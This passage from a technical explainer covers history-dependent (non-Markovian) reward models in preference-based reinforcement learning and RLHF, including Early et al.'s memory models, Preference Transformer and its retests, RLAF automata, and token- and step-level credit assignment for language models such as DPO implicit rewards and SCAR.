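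**Comparing models with and without memory** is useful if nobody can guess which past event matters. Early and colleagues did this with returns computed by a program. On their Key task, a model that scored each step separately had a mean squared error of 7.76 on unseen trajectories, compared with 0.39 for one with memory. They also used a pair of toy problems in which a value counts only while a switch is on. The memoryless model worked when the data recorded the switch's position, but failed when the data recorded only presses of the switch. Every memory test should include a control like the problem with recorded positions, in which memory ought to make no difference.

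Both models need equally careful tuning. Kim and colleagues reported that their transformer, which takes earlier steps into account, produced better agents than a Markovian reward fitted to the same human answers. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) retested eight of their twelve datasets with a better-tuned Markovian model:

| Reward model | Average score of the trained agent, eight datasets |
|---|---|
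| Markovian, as Kim and colleagues ran it | 67.6 |
| Transformer, as Kim and colleagues ran it | 79.2 |
| Markovian, retuned | 83.7 |

The retuned model beat the transformer on five of the eight datasets. Part of the improvement probably came from training on random sub-sections of the clips, which the paper describes as unsuitable for models with memory. The retest left out four maze tasks where the transformer's original advantage was largest. The scores also measure trained agents, whose performance depends on more than the reward model, so they can't replace a comparison of held-out loss.

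### Noise, disagreement or a missing state

A loss near 0.693 isn't enough for a diagnosis, because judges who toss a coin produce the same figure. The following patterns help to separate the possible causes:

| Cause | Same judge, same question again | Crossed early halves | What lowers held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | answers vary | no reversal | very little |
| Disagreement between judges | answers are stable | no reversal | a separate model for each judge |
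| Unequal or peak-based weights | answers are stable | strength may change, but no reversal | another way of combining moments |
| Missing state | answers are stable | preference can reverse | a history feature or memory |

Asking a judge the same questions more than once shows how much of the loss is due to noise. If the judge gives the same answer 95% of the time, a perfect model of that judge would have a loss of about 0.20. A reward model stuck at 0.69 on those questions is missing something that the judge uses consistently. Noise may do less damage than a missing state. Early and colleagues tested the effect of noise by randomly swapping labels between trajectories. On all but one measure, they had to corrupt at least 30% of the labels before their best memory model did as badly as the memoryless model did with clean labels.

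Disagreement among judges is easy to mistake for dependence on history, and a dataset may contain both, as Yuan and colleagues' reward model allows. The crossed halves separate the two. If every judge adds up Markovian rewards, each judge favours K over W equally often with either late half. The pooled share favouring K is then also the same for both questions, however much the judges disagree, provided the same people answer both.

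Pooling can create a different problem when judges differ in patience. Suppose one judge's discount factor is 0.9, another's is 0.5, and the system adds their discounted returns. The two judges' rewards count equally at the start, but after five steps the more patient judge's rewards weigh about 19 times as much as the other's. Although each judge's own reward is Markovian, no single reward that ignores the time step can represent this mixture. Including the time step in the state solves the problem.

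A reversal is good evidence against the common ways of weighing moments, though unusual ones are harder to rule out. If a judge goes by the worst and last moments of a clip, and two clips share a late half, their early halves can affect the judgement only through their worst moments, so the clip with the milder early half is never judged worse. When the clips share an early half instead, such a judge can produce reversals, so that version of the test is less useful here. Judging by regret also produces no reversals when the late half is shared, because regret is a sum over steps.

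This is also why the proof needed a judge who dislikes waste. If the judge had treated KW and WW as equally bad, a Markovian reward could still have fitted the judgements. K and T would earn one point each, and the judge would add up the points but report a success only if the total reached 2. No rule that favours higher totals can explain a preference for K before T and against K before W.

If reversals persist after the designer has added every plausible feature, the next step is to check whether the judges' preferences contain cycles. The designer can take three complete clips, ask each judge about all three pairs several times, and add up the log-odds around the triangle. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this sum is zero whatever scores the clips have. If a judge prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, each 70% of the time, the sum is 2.5. Before giving up on a single reward, the designer can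 ask that judge about speed, stability and position separately, since the cycle may come from the way the judge combines them.

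## Fitting and using reward models that remember the trajectory

If judgements depend on something missing from the recorded state, and nobody can say what it is, the reward model has to learn what to remember. Early and colleagues let each step's reward depend on a hidden state $h$ as well as on the recorded state and action:

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t).$$

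The function $\delta$ updates the hidden state after each step, starting from a fixed value $h_0$. In their Key task, $h$ is 0 until the agent enters the key zone and 1 from then on, and the treasure gives a reward only if $h$ is 1. The reward uses $h_{t+1}$ because the model updates the hidden state before computing the reward, so the agent already counts as holding the key on the step when it picks it up. The model has to estimate $R$, $\delta$ and $h_0$ together from only trajectories and their scores.

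This is a case of *multiple instance learning*, a branch of machine learning in which items come in bags and only the bags have labels. For example, a pathologist may mark a whole tissue slide as cancerous without marking the cells responsible. Here the trajectory is the bag, its steps are the items and its return is the label. Many methods in this field ignore the order of the items, so they would treat fetching the key before the treasure the same as fetching it afterwards. Early and colleagues therefore started from a method that processes the items in order.

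### Four ways to score the steps

Three of their four networks contain a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a short list of numbers. The list serves as the hidden state, and the rule for updating it serves as $\delta$. Training reduces the squared error between predicted and true returns in all four:

1. The memoryless model scores each step separately and adds up the scores, as the standard method does.
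2. The total-only model reads the whole trajectory and predicts its return from the final contents of the memory. It produces no step rewards, so Early and colleagues credit each step with the change in the prediction, as RUDDER does.
3. The step-reward model predicts a reward after each step from the memory and adds up these rewards, so training corrects the rewards themselves.
4. The direct-link model works like the step-reward model, but its reward predictor also receives the current step's features directly. The memory then has to hold only what matters about the past.

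### Tests on computed returns

Four of the five test tasks take place on a map, last 100 steps and record only the agent's position. In Timer, the treasure zone subtracts 1 point per step during the first half of the trial and adds 1 point per step during the second. In Moving, the treasure zone slides from side to side. In Key, the agent must visit the key zone first, and in Charger, the treasure zone gives more reward the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone. The fifth task adapts Lunar Lander, a standard test in which a spacecraft has to land. In this version, the spacecraft must also stay on the pad for 50 steps, take off again and hover until step 500.

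A program computed every label from the true reward. The models therefore learned from exact total scores for thousands of trajectories, not from choices between clips, and no people took part. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted returns on unseen trajectories:

| Model | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 130.8 | 22.2 | 7.76 | 7.78 | 2.30 |
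| Total-only | 3.15 | 13.0 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Step-reward | 7.31 | 11.1 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 1.22 |
| Direct-link | 0.61 | 5.31 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

Memory helped on every task. However, the Lunar Lander figures look better than a typical run would, because they cover only the best five of each model's ten training runs. Most of the discarded runs got stuck at a return error of about 2.1, barely better than a model with no memory. Early and colleagues also picked the best five by the error in their step rewards, which a real project couldn't measure because it wouldn't know the true step rewards.

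The total-only model predicted returns best on Key and Lunar Lander, but its step rewards were poor:

| Model | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0.217 | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.025 |
| Total-only | 101.8 | 3.03 | 0.010 | 0.037 |
| Step-reward | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Direct-link | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Training corrects the total-only model's prediction just at the end of a trajectory, so its earlier predictions can be almost anything. Suppose it predicts 40, −15, 22 and 6 over four steps, and the true return is 6. The step rewards are then 40, −55, 37 and −16. They add up to 6 because the intermediate predictions cancel, but an agent trained on them would seek out the first step and avoid the second for no reason.

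A model with a small step error can still predict the return poorly. On Moving, the memoryless model and the step-reward model had almost the same step error, but the memoryless model's return error was twice as large. An error of 0.05 is small at a single step, but if it has the same sign at all 100 steps, it shifts the return by 5.

The direct-link model was the one that held up well when Early and colleagues swapped labels at random. They left Lunar Lander out of that test because its models took too long to train. The test also gives little evidence about biases that judges share, because a model with memory would learn such a bias instead of averaging it out.

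### The agent needs the memory too

Suppose a reward model perfectly tracks whether the robot has the key, but the four-cell robot from the first example sees only which cell it is in. In cell 2, it can't tell whether it is setting out or coming back with the key. If it always goes left there, it moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever. If it always goes right, it reaches the treasure without the key and scores −2. Its best option is to choose at random, going left about 55% of the time, which earns 1.1 points on average instead of 6.

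If this robot knew the time step, it could go left on the first move and right afterwards, but knowing the time step would not be enough if its moves sometimes failed. In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) prove that there are tasks in which a policy without memory falls short by about the same amount in every trial, however long it trains and even if it knows the time step.

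Early and colleagues therefore give the agent both the reward model's reward and its updated hidden state after each action. The reward is Markovian in the recorded state and hidden state taken together, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent. Agents trained on the true reward but without the hidden state did poorly. Agents that received the direct-link model's rewards and hidden state performed closest to agents given the true rewards and hidden state.

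On Timer and Lunar Lander, they did even better than agents with the true reward and true hidden state. Agents trained with any of the three memory models learned to stay on the landing pad, but only those using the direct-link model reliably learned to hover, for which they earned about 200 points at their peak. Early and colleagues suggest that this model's hidden state was easier to use than the true step count, and that some errors in its rewards may have guided the agent towards hovering. However, the model had an advantage that a new project would lack, because its training trajectories came from agents that had practised on the true reward and so included successful flights.

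### Adding memory to comparisons

Kim and colleagues brought memory to human choices with Preference Transformer. It keeps the logistic form of the Bradley–Terry model but scores each clip with a weighted sum:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_t w^1_t\,\hat r^1_t - \sum_t w^2_t\,\hat r^2_t\Big).$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step $t$, while the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip, including later steps. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, the model is the same as the standard one.

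A *transformer* is a neural network that builds each output from a mixture of its inputs and learns how much of each to use. The first part of Kim and colleagues' network summarises the clip up to each step. The last layer turns each summary into a reward and also computes a table of how relevant every step is to every other. Each row of the table adds up to 1, and the weight of a step is the average of its column. The weights therefore also add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the rewards.

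Suppose a robot walks well for two steps and then falls, with rewards of 1, 1 and −2. The plain sum is 0. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the score is −0.8, so the model predicts a 31% chance that a person would prefer this clip to one that scores 0.

The agent then trains only on the unweighted rewards $\hat r_t$. At each step, the model reads the last 100 steps and outputs the newest reward. Weighting that reward while the agent is acting would be hard, because the weight depends on steps that haven't happened yet. In the example, the agent's total for the clip is 0, although the model predicts that a judge would mark the clip down. The agent is therefore not maximising the score that predicts the judge's choices.

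### Results with human answers

Kim and colleagues answered the comparisons themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per task. They followed written rules, such as ranking an overturned robot lower even if it was nearer the goal. For comparison, they fitted a Markovian model and an adaptation of Early and colleagues' direct-link model to the same answers. They then repeated everything with answers from a program that picks the clip with the higher total reward. The table gives the average score or success rate of the trained agents:

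| Tasks and judge | Markovian | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, people | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Mazes, program | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Walking and hopping, people | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Walking and hopping, program | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm, people | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| Robot arm, program | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

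In the mazes, Preference Transformer led the Markovian model by 29 points with human answers and by 24 with the program's answers. The program adds up Markovian rewards, as the standard method assumes, so most of that lead can't come from the way people judge. Kim and colleagues think that access to the past helped the model produce rewards that guide the agent better. The walking and hopping tasks look more like evidence about how people judge, since a 21-point lead with human answers almost disappeared with the program's.

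A demonstration with Hopper, the one-legged robot, gives clearer evidence for using memory. Hopper learned to do double backflips with a Preference Transformer reward fitted to 300 human answers, but failed to learn them with a Markovian reward. The current state doesn't show how many times the robot has already turned over.

Unlike Early and colleagues, Kim and colleagues gave most of their agents only the current state. When they added the previous step's predicted reward as an input, the average score fell from 49.4 to 37.8 in the mazes and from 83.7 to 76.9 on walking and hopping. They attribute the drop to settings tuned for agents without memory. A single number also captures little of the past, and the benchmarks score agents on rewards that depend only on the present. The drop is therefore weak evidence against giving an agent the hidden state when the task requires it.

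### Later comparisons

The retuned Markovian model in *Inverse Preference Learning* outscored the transformer on average, but that retest omitted the mazes. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) includes them. About 100 paid workers with no background in robotics compared clips, and the project fitted both a Markovian model and a transformer based on Kim and colleagues' design. On the same four mazes that Kim and colleagues used, with the same kind of learning algorithm (implicit Q-learning), the Markovian model averaged 51.7 and the transformer 51.1, whereas the transformer had led by 29 points in Kim and colleagues' results. The labels and the code were different, so this isn't an exact repeat.

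Over a wider set of tasks, with three algorithms that learn from fixed recordings, the transformer looks better:

| Learning algorithm | Walking and running, Markovian / transformer | Mazes | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 73.3 / 69.1 | 55.9 / 56.1 | 49.3 / 54.1 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 50.1 / 55.7 | 37.1 / 50.1 | 40.2 / 42.2 |
| TD3+BC | 51.9 / 71.8 | 23.8 / 25.4 | 1.8 / 5.6 |

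The transformer has the higher average in eight of the nine comparisons, but results on individual datasets vary widely. On one set of Hopper recordings, the Markovian model scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.7 with implicit Q-learning, but 1.8 and 53.0 with conservative Q-learning. The reward models were trained on the same human labels in both cases, so these scores depend heavily on how a particular algorithm interacts with a particular reward.

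Kim and colleagues put no restriction on their Markovian reward model's output, which may explain part of their results. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that Markovian rewards lead to much worse agents on some walking and hopping tasks when the output is unrestricted. It therefore allows no negative rewards on the Hopper and Walker tasks, where a fall ends the trial. On one Hopper dataset, Kim and colleagues' Markovian model averaged 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30.3, as one would expect if most runs failed completely and a few didn't. This is probably the problem of the undetermined constant, since an agent that loses points at every step may do best by falling over.

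Giving a reward model memory can also introduce new errors. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, with crowd labels from Uni-RLHF, training on Preference Transformer's rewards produced worse and less stable agents than training on Markovian rewards. A plot of one 712-step Hopper trial suggests why. The Markovian reward changed with the robot's jumps, landings and final fall. The transformer's reward barely responded to them, and for the first 600 steps it repeated a pattern every 200 steps, the length of the training clips.

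The model was trained on sequences of at most 200 steps, and cutting long trials into 200-step pieces resets its memory at the start of each piece. Kim and colleagues' procedure, which moves the window forward one step at a time, should avoid these sudden resets, but it still loses anything that happened before the window began, such as a key picked up 101 steps ago.

Context helped more in the 2026 tests of PrefMoE, where it accounted for most of PrefMoE's gain over a plain model. Many researchers still leave memory out by default. Zhou and Biyik define the reward on the current state alone, and Hwang and colleagues define it on the current state and action. Because the scores of Markovian models have depended so much on tuning, a designer should first tune a Markovian model well, then add memory if the crossed-clip test shows reversals.

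### How much data a hidden state can require

Kausik and colleagues study the problem theoretically. Their judge has an internal state that changes over the trajectory, such as a reader's growing irritation with a text. The judge gives feedback at some or all of the steps, either as scores or as choices between two trajectories. The guarantees assume that the history fully determines the internal state. They also assume that the true reward, the rule for the internal state and the environment's dynamics each belong to a family of candidates given to the algorithm in advance.

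The obvious approach is to treat the whole history as the state. A robot with four cells and two moves has eight possible steps, so a 20-step trial could have up to $8^{20}$ histories, or about a billion billion. Kausik and colleagues reduce the data needed by using the fact that only the reward depends on the past. The algorithm can learn how the environment responds from current states and actions, so the data needed for that part no longer grow exponentially with the length of the trial. The amount of data needed to learn the reward depends on how varied the candidate reward models are, and can still be large.

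Their example is a combination lock that clicks for each correct digit, provided that all the earlier digits are right. With four dials of ten digits, someone who listens for clicks needs at most 40 tries, while someone who learns only at the end whether the lock has opened may need 10,000. (In the paper's version the click is sometimes too faint to hear, so some tries must be repeated.) Kausik and colleagues prove that if feedback comes only at the end, no algorithm can keep the number of tries from growing exponentially with the number of dials. With feedback at every digit, an algorithm that learns the value of each history can use the fact that each stage builds on the last.

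Judging a whole trajectory gives feedback only at the end. Most tasks are easier to learn from such feedback than a combination lock is, because partial success usually looks better than none. But if a judge can comment on separate stages of a long task, those comments may be far more useful than additional overall verdicts.

Comparisons create another problem when an algorithm chooses which two policies to show the judge. If it treats the strength of the judge's preference as its reward, it will learn to pair a good policy with a terrible one. Kausik and colleagues' algorithm instead considers only policies that might still be the best, and compares the two whose difference is most uncertain.

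### Writing the memory down

A designer who knows the stages of a task can supply the memory directly instead of learning it from data. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) supplies it as a *finite automaton*, a list of stages with rules for moving between them. In the paper's game Dungeon Quest, an agent needs a key to open a chest, finds a sword in the chest, and can defeat a dragon only with the sword and a shield. The automaton's current stage shows which of these steps the agent has completed.

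The automaton also replaces the judge. A program counts the subgoals each trajectory completes in the right order, subtracts a small penalty for the distance to the next one, and prefers the trajectory with the higher score. If each subgoal adds 100 points and each remaining cell subtracts 1, a trajectory that has completed two subgoals and is three cells from the next scores 197. It beats a trajectory that has completed one subgoal and is one cell from the next, which scores 99. The reward model is trained only on which trajectory won, not on the scores. Both the reward model and the agent receive the automaton's current stage, so the setup matches Early and colleagues' except that the hidden state doesn't have to be discovered.

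Alinejad and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks, from small grids to a warehouse robot with 12 recorded quantities. Their agents usually learned more efficiently than agents trained on a hand-written reward or on rewards taken directly from the automaton. They also prove that the trained agent comes close to the best possible one under four assumptions:

- The preferences agree with some true return, by a clear margin.
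- A reward on the state and stage can express those preferences.
- The fitted return is close to the true one for most trajectories.
- The agent keeps trying every action in every situation.

The third assumption matters most. Rankings alone don't guarantee it, because they determine the order of the returns but not their size.

RLAF provides no evidence about human judgement, but it offers a simple remedy for a failure like the missing key, since a designer could keep the automaton as the memory and ask people for the preferences. Alinejad and colleagues acknowledge that building an automaton is difficult for large tasks. It would be even harder for the gymnastics routine, which has no exactly defined stages.

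### Credit that moves between steps

Memory gives a reward model more ways to fit the same judgements. In the two-step game with the key (K), the treasure (T) and waiting (W), two reward functions with memory both reproduce the judge's scores exactly:

| Trajectory | Judge's score | Pays at the treasure | Pays for the key, then takes it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT | 1 | 0 + 1 | 1 + 0 |
| KW | 0 | 0 + 0 | 1 − 1 |
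| WT | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| WW | 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |

Judgements of complete trajectories can't distinguish the two functions. The difference doesn't matter if the agent always finishes the trial and counts both steps equally. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, the second function gives KW 0.1 points instead of 0, so an agent that can't reach the treasure will fetch the key even though the key is useless to it. If the trial can stop after one step, the agent keeps the whole point.

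Preference Transformer can also produce the same score from different combinations of weights and rewards. The clip of the falling robot scored −0.8 with rewards of 1, 1 and −2 and unequal weights. It scores the same with equal weights of one third and rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and −3.6. The predicted choice is identical, but the agent receives only the rewards, not the weights, so its total is 0 in the first case and −2.4 in the second. One network has to fit all the clips, which rules out some combinations, but a few hundred comparisons may still leave many possible.

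Longer clips let a model connect events that lie further apart, but they make credit assignment harder, the cost that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accepted.

A memory may also store information irrelevant to the task. On Key, the direct-link model's hidden state separated agents that held the key from those that didn't, but it also separated them by where they had started, which has no effect on the reward. Early and colleagues could see this because they limited the hidden state to two numbers and plotted it. They also ran hand-made paths through the models to check particular moments. One such check, on Timer, showed that the predicted reward took two steps to switch from negative to positive instead of one.

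The same technique can expose quirks in a model fitted to human choices. A designer can build two paths that reach the same situation but differ earlier in ways that shouldn't matter, then check whether the model gives the next step the same reward in both.

### Should an agent serve a bias it has learned?

Some of what a reward model's memory learns will be about the judge rather than the task. Suppose the holiday planner that learns from star ratings can offer two five-day trips. One gives the traveller 6 points of enjoyment every day, and the other gives 4 points a day for four days and 9 on the last. The first trip has the higher total, 30 against 25, but a traveller who follows the peak-end rule will remember it as a 6 and the second as a 9. A planner that maximises ratings will therefore save the money for the last day.

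Early and colleagues ask whether the planner should do this or correct for the bias, and leave the answer to others. They argue that the reward model has to represent the bias either way. If it can't, fitting will put the bias into the step rewards and make last days seem more enjoyable than they are. The designer can choose whether to remove the bias only if the model represents it separately.

The existing methods make that choice by default. An agent trained as Early and colleagues propose receives the full reward and the hidden state, so it optimizes for any bias they contain. Preference Transformer drops its weights before training the agent, which would remove a bias towards striking moments if the weights had captured it. But fitting the model can put that bias into the rewards instead.

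There is a case for giving people what their biased judgments favour. The traveller lives through five days but may remember them for decades, and some people would knowingly accept four duller days for one they will never forget. The case against is strongest when the judge would reject the result if it were laid out for them. Kahneman and colleagues suspected this was true of the students who chose the longer cold-water trial.

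A designer can check by showing the traveller both trips day by day and asking again. If the preference for the spectacular ending disappears, it probably came from the way people recall a trip, and the planner should judge the trips by their individual days. If the traveller still prefers that ending, a mismatch with the total value of the days isn't reason enough to override the choice. The new answer may still depend on the display, as it did for Liersch and McKenzie's students, so it's worth asking with more than one display.

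## Judging whole answers and agent runs of language models

A language model's answer is a trajectory in which each step adds one *token*, a word or part of a word. A judge reads two finished answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices, and the model reads a whole answer before scoring it. It can therefore connect the end of an answer with something near the beginning, unlike a reward model that has no record of the robot's key.

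### One answer as one action

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write out the usual arrangement. The reward model gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$ a single score $r(x,y)$, and the Bradley–Terry model compares the scores of the two answers. When developers later train the language model on these scores, the reward for token $t$ is

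$$R_t = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This reward model is fitted without a sum over tokens, so the judge may combine the parts of an answer in any way. If instructions are good only when a warning comes before them, the reward model can learn to give that order a high score. It can also fit the judge who disliked fetching a key without using it, because each complete trajectory has its own score. The whole answer is treated as one action and the prompt as the state. The reward depends only on these two, so it is Markovian by construction. Researchers call such a one-decision problem a *contextual bandit*.

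The undetermined constant is harmless here too, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change how the answers compare. Scores still can't represent cyclic preferences.

The difficulty is the number of possible actions. GPT-2, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows more than 6 billion billion four-token answers. The model chooses one token at a time, and training has to raise or lower the probability of each choice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that developers fit the reward to whole answers but then run a reinforcement learning algorithm that works token by token.

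Some algorithms hardly divide the credit. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average score from each answer's score, and assigns the result to every token in that answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, considers this workable for short answers. But the model DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens per problem on a hard mathematics competition, and in one software-engineering setup, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an agent makes a fatal mistake at turn 3, GRPO penalises the dozens of sensible turns that follow as much as the mistake.

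### The text so far as the state

The reward is still Markovian if we go back to treating each token as a step. In Rafailov and colleagues' formulation, the state is the prompt plus every token so far, and an action adds one more token. Writing "safe" after "The mushroom is" or after "The mushroom is not" is the same action in different states, so its reward can differ.

Text is therefore like the tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each state. Any score for complete answers can be written as a sum of Markovian token rewards, for example by giving the whole score to the last token. So the standard formula can't fail for text as it did when the key was missing, but many different ways of dividing the score among tokens fit the same judgements.

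The state can still lack something that matters to the judge. If repeated apologies increasingly irritate a reader, the state includes the cause, because the apologies are in the text, but it doesn't include irritation left over from a bad day. The text also doesn't show whether a quoted source exists or whether a piece of code runs. If a long agent run exceeds the amount of text the model can take in, its early turns drop out of the state too.

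### Dividing one score among four tokens

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and each word of the answer is one token. Before training on preferences, the model starts with "Sydney" half the time and "Canberra" half the time, and always continues with "is the capital". The reward model gives the Sydney answer −1.2 and the Canberra answer 1.0. Here are four ways to give the tokens of the wrong answer their rewards:

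| Method | Sydney | is | the | capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score to the last token | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Even split | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −1.20 |
| Attention weights | −0.60 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| Implicit rewards | −1.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.61 |

Chan and colleagues proposed the attention method. Their reward model is a transformer, so its last layer gives each token a weight $\alpha_t$. They rescale these weights to add up to 1 over the answer and use them to divide the score:

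$$R_t = \alpha_t\, r(x,y), \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1.$$

The table assumes weights of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The reward model has already calculated them, so the method needs almost no extra computation.

The methods in the first three rows preserve the total reward. A method that does this for every possible answer leaves the best policy unchanged, as RUDDER does, provided that later tokens are not discounted. Chan and colleagues prove that adding the attention rewards to the usual reward on the last token also leaves the best policy unchanged. In practice, they mostly use a weighted average of the two, which keeps the total from doubling.

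They compared three of these methods on three tasks. The table gives the average reward during training:

| Task | Last token only | Even split | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Helpful replies | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

The reward models for the summaries and replies were trained on preference comparisons, while a sentiment classifier scored the film reviews. On the replies, splitting the reward evenly across tokens achieved most of the gain without any information about which tokens mattered, so much of the benefit came from having a reward at every token. Attention was clearly better than the even split only on the film reviews. An automated judge preferred the attention-trained model's replies to the ordinary model's 69% of the time.

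Attention weights are never negative, so every token in a badly scored answer gets a negative reward, even if the token itself is sound. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this. *SCAR* (2025) objects that the weights are only a rough proxy for importance and may not show what each token contributed.

### Rewards implicit in a trained model

The last row of the table comes from *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the *reference model*, the language model before this training, and $\pi$ the model afterwards. The implicit reward of a token is

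$$\hat r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $\beta$ sets how costly it is to depart from the reference model. DPO uses the sum of these rewards as an answer's score in the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts $\pi$ to fit the judges' choices.

With $\beta = 1$, the best compromise between scoring high and staying close to the reference model is to start with "Sydney" 10% of the time and "Canberra" 90% of the time. The implicit reward for "Sydney" is then $\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or −1.61, and for "Canberra" it is $\ln(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.59. The other words get zero because their probabilities haven't changed. All the credit goes to the word that decided the answer, even though only complete answers were compared.

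Rafailov and colleagues show why this happens. For the best policy under this compromise,

$$\hat r_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the original reward for the token and $V$ is the value of the text so far, including the cost of departing from the reference model. The prompt has a value of 0.41. After "Sydney", the rest of the answer is certain and the value falls to −1.2, a change of −1.61. Nothing changes after that until the last token, when the reward of −1.2 arrives and cancels the value. The implicit reward is thus an advantage, which links DPO to the regret model.

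Adding up the implicit rewards cancels the intermediate values and leaves the original score minus the value of the prompt. Both answers' totals are 0.41 lower than their scores, so the difference between them is still 2.2 and the Canberra answer still has a 90% chance of being preferred. Rafailov and colleagues prove that some set of implicit rewards can reproduce the preferences and the best policy of any token reward function, provided the answers start from the same prompt and run to the end. The proof covers only what DPO can represent, and how close a trained model comes to the true advantages depends on its data.

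There is little direct evidence that implicit rewards assign credit correctly to individual tokens. In a summary of a post about a job offer, Rafailov and colleagues changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit rewards identified the wrong salary and position and changed little elsewhere. This result is encouraging, but it comes from selected texts and doesn't measure how often the credit is right.

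They also tested the rewards indirectly by searching for more likely summaries, which is in theory equivalent to searching for a higher reward. Keeping five candidate summaries at each step raised the win rate by 10–15% against the summaries people had preferred, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and worse, a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the implicit reward.

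The sign of an implicit reward can also mislead. The average implicit reward over answers the reference model would write can't be above zero. In the Australian example it is −0.51. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred answers, and DPO should then make even those answers less likely on average. Only comparisons between answers to the same prompt are informative.

According to the analysis in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), training on one answer affects the reward for another partly through a factor that depends on the exact tokens in both. Two answers that mean the same thing in different words may therefore get different rewards.

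### Credit for segments and reasoning steps

A single token is often too small to judge. SCAR divides an answer into segments and calculates each segment's *Shapley value*, a game theory measure of how much a member adds to a team. Suppose a reward model scores an empty answer 0, a medical recommendation alone 0.2, a warning alone 0, and the two together 1. If the recommendation comes first, it adds 0.2 and the warning adds 0.8. If the warning comes first, the warning adds 0 and the recommendation adds 1. Averaging over both orders gives the recommendation 0.6 and the warning 0.4.

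Shapley values always add up to the score of the full answer minus the score of an empty one, so they preserve the best policy. They also account for parts that add more to the score together than they do separately, which a fixed reward for each part cannot do. Computing them exactly for an answer with 20 segments requires scoring about a million subsets, so, as Zhang notes, SCAR estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

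Other methods from 2025 assign credit to steps in mathematical reasoning, where a program can check the final answer and no human preferences are needed. SPRO removes one step at a time and measures how far the chance of a correct answer falls. According to Zhang, this made training 3.4 times as efficient as with GRPO. But the credits needn't add up to a fixed total. If a solution has two steps and fails without either, each gets full credit, for a total of 2. If either of two arguments would have been enough, neither gets any.

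PURE changes the training objective rather than redistributing a total. It replaces the sum of step scores with the minimum, judging a partial solution by the worst step still to come, because a model rewarded for the sum can make up for an error with many safe, high-scoring steps. For example, four steps scoring 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 add up to 2.9, more than the 2.4 from four steps at 0.6, but the first solution contains a step that is probably wrong. One wrong step can invalidate a proof, so the minimum is arguably closer to how a mathematician would judge it.

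Implicit rewards can also be summed over a reasoning step or a turn. Zhang lists iStar (2025) among methods that extract step-level credit from models trained with DPO.

### Agents that act over many turns

An *agent* in this field is a language model that searches the web, runs commands or uses other tools. Each turn contains an action and the environment's response, and the agent usually sees only part of the environment. Zhang's survey, first published in April 2026 and updated to July, covers 69 papers, 56 of which propose a method of assigning credit. Of those methods, 31 deal with agents and 21 with reasoning in a single answer.

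The survey includes a proof that it may be impossible to tell from a text log even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent downloads a file from server A or server B, and uses information missing from the log to always choose a server that is working. It uses each server half the time. The logs would look the same whether A always works and B works half the time, or B always works and A works half the time. Yet choosing A over B raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by 50 points in the second.

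Restarting the run from the same point and trying both servers would settle the question. The restart has to restore the servers' state as well as the text, for the same reason that the crossed-clip test needs a simulator with saved states.

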